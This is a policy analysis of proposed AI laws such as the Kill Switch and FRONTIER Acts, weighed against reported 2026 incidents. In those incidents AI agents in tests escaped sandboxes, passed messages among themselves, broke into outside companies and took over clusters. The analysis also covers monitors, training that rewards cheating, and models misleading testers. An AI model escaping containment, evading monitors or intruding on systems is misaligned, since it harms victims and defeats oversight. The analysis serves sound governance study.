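The first problem is uncertainty about scope. California and New York require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the length of use, or how much the company relies on the results. Illinois copied the phrase without defining it either. In the EU, the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually settle part of the question.

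The second gap is that companies assess their models at fixed times, although internal models can change every day. The state laws let the company decide when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. The EU code requires a new assessment when a model gains tools or computing power, but the company judges whether the change matters. In Kwon and Casper's example, a model passes an assessment in January, then is trained daily and newly connected to other systems in February. Each change may look minor even if together they make the model far more capable.

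OpenAI's experience suggests how much a quarterly report could miss. Agents had reached the internet by May 26 and ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, 46 days later. If a company reports every 91 days, on dates unrelated to events, the chance that a report falls due in a given 46-day period is 46/91, or about half. A report due in that period would have been useful only if the company had recognised the problem and included it in an assessment, and OpenAI's leaders had not recognised it.

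The third gap is that regulators cannot tell which internal models exist or what they can do. New York's registration will identify the companies but not their models. SB 315 goes further with its audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the law also protects employees who raise concerns. The EU can now demand access to models, but it has to know what to ask for.

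California has done the least to close this gap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety measures while the government checks their claims. But Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 has no independent way to verify the summaries companies submit. The report recommends that California improve its ability to assess models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

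## How the proposals made since July 2026 match the incidents

Lawmakers, agencies and companies have proposed many new controls since the Hugging Face breach became public. One way to compare them is to ask whether each would have addressed a cause of the breach, limited the harm, sped up disclosure, or done none of these if it had been in force in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first left one another messages.

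This test is generous because it assumes that agencies had finished writing the detailed rules and that OpenAI obeyed them. It also covers only one breach, so a proposal that fails it can still reduce some other risk. But when a politician cites the breach as a reason to pass a bill, it is fair to ask what the bill would have changed.

### Two bills that are older than they look

The AI Kill Switch Act was drafted before the breach was announced, although it looks like a reaction to it. The posted draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) sets out these dates. Its headline is misleading because the agents had entered Hugging Face's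 servers on July 11 and, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Representatives Lieu and Nathaniel Moran formally introduced the bill on July 23.

The other main bill, the FRONTIER Act, is dated July 22, but its origins are also older. Its lead sponsor, Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes it as part of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act. On June 4, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft by Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan. Moran had introduced a separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in late June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

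These bills are closer to the ready-made proposals that Kingdon described, so any poor fit with the breach is not due to their sponsors' preoccupation with it. The breach did give the sponsors a reason to hurry. On August 6 Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) told CNBC that Congress needed to pass his bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies.

Progress in Congress has been slow. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as referred to House committees on July 23. The bill was still pending there in early September. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

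### What the Kill Switch Act would require

The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that sell access to a very large AI system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system is large enough if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. OpenAI would qualify through its products. OpenAI describes the research model behind the breach as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model may also have passed the $100 million threshold.

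These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. After such an incident, the department's secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day, and asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, which investigators would need to reconstruct what happened.

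Lieu's announcement describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The draft grants a narrower power, which the secretary can use only after determining that a covered incident has occurred.

A bigger problem is that the definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Outside such testing, covered incidents include a model interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping its developer's control, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

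The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, but it also exempts "other structured testing", which suggests that a test is exempt even if the environment is not controlled. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a structured test with set tasks and a grader. On that reading, their breach of Hugging Face's servers would have required no report and allowed no shutdown order. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended at the edge of the sandbox, but the exemption's wording makes this difficult. The same exemption would cover Anthropic's four break-ins and its visa applications.

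The bill might instead have covered the quieter events of May, because they happened during training rather than testing. OpenAI would have had to report by about June 10, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face, if the internet access that one of its teams noticed in May was a covered incident and if the team's knowledge counted as the company's. Both conditions are doubtful. On the first, the bill defines a loss of control as a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend, but these agents were using unintended means to pursue the task OpenAI had given them.

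Some exemption makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that had to report every instance would have less reason to test. But the exemption could end when a model affects a system outside the test, without any disadvantage to testers.

### When a shutdown would have helped

Suppose the bill had covered the breach after all. The time that a misbehaving model keeps running has three parts:

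Running time = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

A kill switch shortens only the time between an alert and the shutdown. The agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI's alert came about eight days later, on July 19. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that. A perfect switch, pressed the moment the alert arrived, would have cut the running time from about 197.5 hours to 192, or by less than 3%. It would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion itself on July 13. OpenAI might have benefited, because its timeline for July 19 places the takeover of one of its research clusters between the alert and the shutdown.

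The result depends heavily on when someone presses the switch. The table assumes that OpenAI would have kept the model off until it had fixed the problem.

| Moment | What OpenAI knew | What a shutdown could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet | All the break-ins of July |
| June 27 | On-call staff had traced an alert to the test and found the message board | All the break-ins of July |
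| July 10 | Nothing, but the monitors OpenAI had by August would have raised an alert by about then | The intrusion into Hugging Face, though probably not the one at Modal on July 9 |
| July 13 | Nothing, although Hugging Face had just cut the agents off | Six days of attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
| July 19 | An alert had revealed unusual activity | A few more hours of attacks on OpenAI's own systems |

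On June 27, OpenAI had a warning and the means to stop the test, and its staff decided to continue. A legal duty to have a kill switch would not have changed that decision, but a rule on which findings require a pause might have. The bill contains no such rule for companies. Under the bill, the department would only consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, when there is evidence of a credible risk.

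Stopping one model may also leave part of the danger in place. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that on July 19 a different internal model, in a separate test, found signing-key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the Hugging Face incident, copying private test data into a public dataset. Switching off only the main model would not have stopped either of these models.

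The switch could still be useful. The August monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the intrusion into Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI had acted only as fast as it did on July 19, it could then have started stopping the agents at least 18 hours before the intrusion. The Kill Switch Act would also help if a company had detected the problem but did not want to lose money by stopping, or if agents had taken over the machinery needed to stop them.

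### The FRONTIER Act and the warnings before July

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) matches the incidents better than California's SB 53, mainly because it counts losing control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for evaluations applies only to deception. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security once it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

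The bill does not define "loss of control", but the phrase seems to fit agents that take over an internal service and reach the internet against their developer's wishes. If it does, the deadlines would have been as follows:

| What OpenAI learned | Report due | Compared with the Hugging Face intrusion on July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had reached the internet (about May 26) | May 29 | 43 days before |
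| Agents taking a test had taken over a shared service (June 27) | June 30 | 11 days before |
| Its models had broken into Hugging Face (July 20) | July 23 | 12 days after |

OpenAI told the public on July 21, so the bill's last deadline would have added nothing, and only the earlier ones could have made a difference. The May deadline is less certain to have applied than the other, because the agents were in a training run and the bill, like SB 53, defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with a certain amount of computing.

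An early report might not have led the government to act. The under secretary would have had to review it in confidence, so Hugging Face would not have known about it. The bill includes a power to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Using that power requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as in SB 53, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An official reading about a message board in June would have had trouble making that finding.

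The duty might have worked better inside OpenAI. If a company has 72 hours to decide whether it must report something to the government, its engineers will probably have to tell lawyers and senior managers. The leaders who dealt with the July outage could have learned from a report in May or June what the May team had seen. This is a guess about how one company would have behaved, but it is the most direct way either bill could have addressed a cause of the breach.

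The bill would also require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed, independent verification organisation. This applies to companies that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The organisation would have access to unredacted records and would report at least every six months. Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, whereas the verification organisation would also judge whether the framework is good enough. It might therefore have asked why OpenAI's reasoning monitors covered many of its training runs but not its cybersecurity tests, even if OpenAI had never promised to monitor the tests. However, it would first have had to notice the gap. The bill also leaves "internal use" as vague as SB 53 does.

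In return, Trahan's summary says, the bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, objects that it also dropped the Great American AI Act's protections for whistleblowers. Employees, like other members of the public, could send confidential reports to the under secretary, but their employers could still retaliate. California's own whistleblower protections might survive, since the summary does not list whistleblowing among the subjects closed to states.

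It is unclear how much this omission would have mattered in May. In OpenAI's account, a team's findings did not reach the right people, and there is no sign that anyone was afraid to speak. Whistleblower protection is more useful when managers know about a danger and want to hide it.

### Reports that depend on someone looking

Several other proposals concern reporting. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, which may not have required the company to report the breach. A wider definition of a critical safety incident would help if it included the warnings of May and June. Adding only completed break-ins would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the breach the day after it understood what had happened.

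The same is true of the White House task force's disclosure process. Curi, Caputo and Fried of Axios traced the White House's reporting mandate to Anthropic's October disclosures about visa applications and a false police tip. Those cases show a limit of every reporting duty that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic learned of both the visa applications and its January break-in only by going back through old records. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the 72 hours for reporting would not have started until someone read those records, and neither bill would explicitly require a company to search them.

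Neither bill would require a developer to tell the victim. The reports they require go to the government, and the Kill Switch Act exempts nonpublic information in them from public records laws. Two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the break-ins, and a company in that position would not learn from a confidential report to a federal department which passwords it needs to change.

In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued practices for incidents in training and testing. The breach developed in those stages, and guidance on them could have improved how OpenAI handled its warnings in May and June. But practices help only if a company adopts them, and OpenAI already had an on-call team, which investigated the June alert and reached the wrong conclusion.

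ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue met OpenAI's executives and asked them to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI published a full technical report a month later. The computing power would not have addressed any cause at OpenAI, but it could have limited the harm, because the victim was the one that ended the intrusion. Better defences would also help against attackers whom American law cannot reach.

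### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further than either bill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. He opposes a general pause but wants legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI labs, and let the government block risky training. He would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

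Placing evaluators inside the company, an idea Toner also raised in July, is the part most likely to have mattered. One of them might have heard about the message board in May or asked on July 7 why testing was about to resume. Evaluators who are present every day are more likely to catch a problem that develops over six weeks than assessors who report twice a year. But the evaluators could still have made the same mistake as OpenAI's on-call staff.

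The power to block training would have applied at the right time, since the research model was in training in May and June while unauthorised behaviour was increasing. But OpenAI measured that increase only afterwards, with monitors it had improved using hindsight. To use this power in May, the government would have needed evidence that OpenAI did not have, so the power has the same weakness as a kill switch.

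The waiting period would not have prevented or limited the breach. It is meant to address a different danger, in which AI systems build stronger successors faster than people can check them. The breach is therefore not evidence for or against the waiting period.

### Objections to the proposals

Delangue thinks existing cybersecurity law is probably enough. Some evidence supports him, because officials started investigating without a new law. Sabin reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. The threat of a lawsuit can also make a company more careful before anything goes wrong.

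Existing law has two weaknesses in such cases. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally break into a computer, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to do so. A victim can sue for negligence instead, but only if it knows about the break-in and can tell whose model was responsible. Hugging Face knew about the break-in a week before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models. Delangue's argument is therefore stronger against new penalties than against new duties to monitor and disclose.

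The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, warns that added scrutiny can delay models that defenders need. Such a delay would be a real disadvantage for defenders, since attackers will not wait for an American regulator and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Delays can also happen without any law. By late August, OpenAI had postponed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices.

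How much a proposal would delay defenders' access to new models depends on its details. Requiring a report after an incident delays nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must publish a report on a new model by the day it releases the model, but does not need the government's permission. For security reasons, the developer may release a model confidentially and publish the report later, provided the under secretary gets the report at once, so a company could give defenders a new model first. Amodei's waiting period would apply to using a model to build its successor, so defenders could have the model in the meantime. CEPA's warning applies more to compulsory outside testing before release and to any order that suspends a model.

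Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic could benefit from rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, and its staff would know more than any official about how to write the tests. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 raises the same suspicion.

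But a proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right. The shipping executive who warned the Senate about lifeboats in 1913 had a financial motive too. Who would bear the costs matters more than the author's motive. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion, which protects newcomers until they grow. It also requires the verification organisations to be independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they are. Amodei's outline would need similar limits to answer Sacks, whose objection would be much stronger if the costs fell on every developer.

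The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, raises the opposite concern, arguing that safeguards must also cover AI used out of public view. The FRONTIER Act would partly meet this demand by requiring large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on another schedule that the under secretary accepts. The Kill Switch Act has no special duties for internal deployment, although its rules on shutdown and reporting appear to cover it. The FRONTIER Act also leaves a gap, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

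### Causes that the proposals leave alone

The table applies the test to each proposal. "Escalation" means the failure to pass on the May warnings and to stop the tests in June.

| Proposal | Stages it reaches | Causes it might have reached | Likely effect on the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Internal and external deployment, perhaps training; exempts structured tests | None directly | None, unless the events of May were reportable |
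| FRONTIER Act | All stages, with doubt about half-trained models | Escalation, through early reports; gaps in monitoring and isolation, through assessors | Earlier disclosure to the government, and some chance of prevention |
| Stronger SB 53 | Depends on the amendment | Escalation, if warnings become reportable | Earlier disclosure to California, at best |
| White House disclosure process | Depends on which incidents it covers | Escalation, if it covers warnings | Little, if it covers only known break-ins |
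| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Training and internal testing | Escalation, if OpenAI had adopted them | Some chance of prevention |
| Amodei's outline | Training, testing and internal deployment | Escalation and gaps in monitoring, through evaluators inside the company | Some chance of prevention |
| Delangue's request | None; it strengthens possible victims | None | Less harm to Hugging Face |

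The proposals are strongest on escalation and disclosure. Neither bill includes a duty that specifically addresses training that rewards cheating, tasks that give a model no safe way to stop, or agents that adopt one another's goals. Amodei's outline has no specific remedy for these causes either, although an evaluator or assessor might raise any of them.

OpenAI's own measures address the incidents most directly. After the breach, it locked away the research model's weights, delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs and increased its training against such behaviour, including training models to stop safely when a task is broken. OpenAI could abandon these measures when competition becomes fiercer. But if it writes them into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California can enforce them for as long as they remain in the framework.

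Lawmakers have some reason to leave these causes to companies, since a statute on how to score training tasks could be out of date within months. A law also does not need to address every root cause. Reliable isolation alone would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but neither bill specifically requires it. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could include a standard for sandboxes. The bill's list of what a framework must cover includes protecting a model's weights from theft, but not protecting other people's computers from the model.

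## What rules centred on laboratory testing could miss

Most of the known incidents of 2026 came from laboratories, partly because companies searched their test records after one test went badly wrong. If lawmakers respond by focusing on tests, they may neglect the harm that people do with models already in use. A perfect sandbox would have protected Hugging Face, but it would not contain a model that anyone can download and run.

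### Models that nobody can recall

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call New York's RAISE Act an important step but say it does not let the state monitor risks from open models or AI agents. The paper summarises a memo they wrote for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They consider a study published in June 2026 even more concerning than OpenAI's breach.

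For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. An ordinary worm relies on a fixed set of flaws, so people can stop it by repairing them. The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, gave theirs an openly available model that could adapt its approach to each machine. In repeated trials on an isolated network, the worm spread without human help to more than half of the machines on average.

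The researchers deliberately gave the machines common weaknesses, so the result does not show how far such a worm would spread in a well-maintained network. They also gave the worm no means of hiding. It harmed nobody, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. But OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them, while the developer of an open model cannot stop copies that others have downloaded.

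New York's law would probably not treat such a model as a frontier model. It uses the same computing threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations in training, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A common estimate of training computation is:

Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 30 billion weights, which can run on a single powerful graphics chip, might train on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. That training would take 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about 5% of the threshold. Matias and Zhang would rather judge risk by how independently an AI system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

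They also want reports from everyone involved in deploying a model, not only its developer. Suppose an accounting firm downloads an open model, a contractor connects it to the firm's bank account, and the resulting agent pays the wrong people. The firm, the contractor and the bank may each know part of what happened, but the model's developer may never hear of it. A wider reporting duty could produce many trivial reports and burden small firms, though the cheaper reporting systems that Matias and Zhang recommend would ease that burden. New York will also let the public report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, but a mistaken payment would fall far short of the law's definition of such an incident.

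### How widely people use agents

The best public evidence on the spread of agents comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to search a website, edit a file or send money. All the tools used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

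Stein sorted the tools by whether they let an agent read information, help it analyse information, or let it change something. The last group's share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, adds that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Of these general-purpose downloads, 95% were of tools that could take actions. So by the end of the period, nearly half of all downloads gave an agent a way to act in a setting that the tool's developer had not restricted.

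Matias and Zhang write that half of "downloaded agents" were designed for unconstrained environments, but these figures count downloads of tools, and one agent may use dozens of them. Stein could not see whether anyone used a tool after downloading it, and the download data cover only 3,854 of the servers that provide tools. An automated system that reinstalls the same software every night can also inflate a download count.

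Most of this use is not especially dangerous either. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads, and most tools that take actions support work with moderate stakes. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers offering tools that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, and some of those payments are irreversible.

A later scan by a security company found a possible concern in 49% of 33,563 server builds, but did not confirm that any of them was a real vulnerability (Mitchell, 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*). Together, the two studies show that the opportunities for harm have multiplied, but they don't measure how much harm has occurred.

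### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to commercial models without permission (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Johnson also reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. A CrowdStrike analyst told a conference that older open models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, had worked well enough for many attackers.

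The NCSC attributed the rise in attacks to AI but gave no count, so outsiders cannot tell whether attacks rose by 20% or tripled. It also said that the weaknesses were old and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thought the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

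Three weeks earlier, officials had described a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in attacks, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements may be true, since victims can take weeks to notice and report a break-in. But the picture changed quickly, and a legislator writing a bill in August could have known little about it.

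Japan has the opposite problem, because it counts leaks precisely but does not officially attribute them to AI. Companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The monthly totals below are from the Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table of recent leaks caused by unauthorised access.

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
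| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate rose fivefold between September and the first half of October. The commission does not mention AI. The link to AI comes from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which says that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI tools but gives no number.

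One attack can also produce several reports, since a company and the contractor that handles its data may both report it. When attackers broke into one Japanese marketing service on November 13, they exposed data from about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each of those companies filed a report, that attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October. Some of October's jump may therefore reflect a few attacks on shared services. But the figures are preliminary and leave out banks and telecommunications companies, so the true total is higher.

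Evidence from both countries indicates that criminals are now using released models against real organisations, often models that no rule on laboratory testing in California or New York would have affected. The evidence cannot support a precise estimate of how much damage AI has added.

### Why laboratories may still deserve priority

Advocates of testing rules can accept all this. The most capable models are inside the laboratories, often with some safeguards switched off. If a model could soon cause a catastrophe without anyone asking it to, it would probably be one of these. Criminals using old models to exploit old weaknesses are a serious problem, but their success is weak evidence of how likely that catastrophe is.

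Laboratory tests also give an early view of what criminals will be able to do. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. For general ability, Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of four months since January.

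These estimates start from a closed model's release, but its developer has the model earlier. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. For a model with a similar delay:

Warning time ≈ 1.5 months before release + 6.5 months until open models catch up = 8 months

A skill that a developer discovers in January could therefore be available to anyone by about September. Those eight months are long enough to repair a lot of software. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, with AI helping to find them.

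Testing before release matters even more for open models than for closed ones, because only a closed model's developer can add a filter after release.

Laboratory incidents can look artificial when the models involved run without safeguards, but the lack of safeguards can also make them informative. After the British tests in which agents took unauthorised actions online, Anthropic pointed out that its models had run without safeguards, and OpenAI said that the test environment did not represent ordinary deployments. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* concludes that the tests don't show how the companies' products will behave in routine use. That is right, but a criminal who downloads a model does not have to keep its safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports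 that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. A test without safeguards may be a better guide to how that model will behave in use than to how ChatGPT will.

This foresight has limits. The estimates of the gap compare skills, and models with similar skills may behave differently. OpenAI's models probed surrounding systems more often after training had rewarded it, and a rival's training might reward something else. Matias and Zhang add that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. Abdullahi, in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, notes that AISI could not tell whether the agents knew they were affecting the real world. If they thought the exercise was fictional, their behaviour is weaker evidence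 of what they would do elsewhere.

A warning also has to reach the people who can use it. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so a hospital would not learn from them which attacks to expect. Some defenders also have much less than eight months to prepare. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, another open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

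Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that progress in open models has undercut the case for restricting access to Anthropic's strongest model. This is persuasive if the goal is to keep a skill away from criminals permanently, but a shorter delay can still be worth having if defenders use it. The NCSC, which had just traced a wave of attacks partly to cheap open models, also warned on December 1 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

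### When a test result becomes a liability

Pressing on testing alone has another cost. Developers choose many of their own tests, and if a bad result brings a penalty, they have a reason to look less hard. A simple model shows when this would matter. Suppose a test costs c and has a probability q of finding a serious problem. Finding it early saves the company B, and reporting it brings a penalty F. A company that cares only about money will run the test if:

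q × (B − F) > c

Suppose a test costs a company $1 million, has a 10% chance of finding a problem, and would save the company $30 million if it did. Without a penalty, the test is worth $3 million on average, so the company runs it. With a penalty of $25 million for each finding, the test is worth only $500,000, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it. In this example, any penalty above $20 million stops the test and leaves any problem it would have found in the product.

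This assumes that a problem the company doesn't look for will never cost it a penalty. Suppose instead that someone else would discover the problem with probability r, and that the company would then pay the same penalty. Skipping the test no longer avoids the whole penalty, and the condition becomes:

q × (B − F + rF) > c

With the same figures, the company runs the test if r is above 20%. Outside scrutiny can therefore preserve the incentive to test. Scrutiny is weakest for internal models, which customers and journalists cannot examine, so penalties for findings are most likely to discourage testing of those models.

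Real companies also test because their staff care about safety and because customers expect it. The calculation shows an incentive to test less, but it doesn't show that any developer has done so. But a finding can cause problems for a company even without a fine. OpenAI's investigation of its breach led to questions from a senator, and Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests while it searched for similar incidents. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should be mandatory because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

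A developer could also run the same number of tests but make them easier to pass. It could give agents less time, remove the internet connection or choose tasks that rarely lead to trouble. Some of these changes are sensible. After its own incident, AISI tightened internet controls and added live monitoring while trying to keep its tests realistic. But a company that wanted clean results could make the same changes and call them safety measures. Keeping agents away from real websites prevents damage to those sites, but it also prevents testers from seeing how the agents would treat them.

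Much depends on what the law penalises.

| Design of the rule | Likely effect on testing | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for every serious finding | Fewer or easier tests | Dangers stay undiscovered |
| A penalty for harming outsiders, at any stage | Better isolation | Tests may become less realistic |
| A penalty for concealing a finding | Little reason to test less | Staff may avoid investigating odd results |
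| A required set of tests on fixed dates | No option to skip them | The company may run them without much effort |
| An exemption for anything that happens in a test | No reason to test less | Victims and governments may never hear of the harm |

The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt tests, which protects the incentive to test but would have left the Hugging Face breach unreported. The three state laws require developers to report critical safety incidents, but having an incident to report is not in itself a violation. Their regular summaries of risk from internal use are due whether or not a test went badly, although a company that assesses less has less to summarise.

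Lawmakers can combine these designs. A law could require a minimum set of tests, make the developer pay for damage to outsiders, and penalise concealment but not dangerous results that stay in the sandbox. A safe harbour, which gives legal protection to companies that report promptly, would reduce F directly.

### What each side would have to show

People who want to prioritise released models would need to estimate how much harm AI has added, meaning the damage from AI-assisted attacks minus the damage the same attackers would have done without AI. The NCSC thinks the tools offer speed more than new abilities, so some of these break-ins would have happened anyway. Investigators could compare similar organisations before and after the tools became common. They could also examine seized computers to see which models attackers had used, and whether they relied on open models or on resold access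 to commercial ones. That distinction matters because a commercial developer can still cut off a reseller.

People who want regulation to focus first on laboratories would need to show that an unreleased model has a substantial chance of causing severe harm, or that tests reliably predict later harm. The first is hard to show before such harm occurs. The second is easier to check because open models catch up with closed ones within months. Researchers could rerun the tests in which closed models behaved badly in early 2026, using open models that have since become equally skilled, and count how often the behaviour recurs. A high rate would make laboratory incidents a good predictor of what released models will do, while a low rate would suggest that the incidents mostly reflect one company's training.

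The best place for a rule depends on how much the rule can reduce each risk, as well as on how large each risk is. Suppose released models add $5 billion of harm a year and laboratories add an expected $2 billion. A rule that halved the laboratory risk would prevent $1 billion of harm. A rule for developers of released models might prevent only 5% of the larger risk, or $250 million, because nobody can recall an open model. Repairing old software promptly might prevent 30% of it, or $1.5 billion, but the organisations that run the software would have to do this, and a law aimed at AI developers would not cover them.

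## Ways to tie rules to risk instead of to the last incident

Nobody has reliable figures for the harm that released and unreleased models cause, and counts of past incidents cannot supply them. Legislators can collect better evidence through wider reporting and outside investigations. They can also write rules that depend less on which incident happened last.

### Wider reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from a failure of the existing rules. The public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers themselves, rather than through legally required reports. Kara adds that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold, and that the EU requires neither an independent investigation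 nor routine sharing of lessons among developers. The table lists Kara's seven recommendations, the error each would correct, and a way each could fail.

| Recommendation | Error it would correct | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Waiting for harm before collecting evidence | Trivial reports bury serious ones |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | A record made up mostly of released products | Staff don't recognise an event as reportable |
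| Investigate serious incidents and near misses independently | Relying on the developer's own account | The scope is too narrow |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Victims who cannot identify the source | Agents lose or fake their identifiers |
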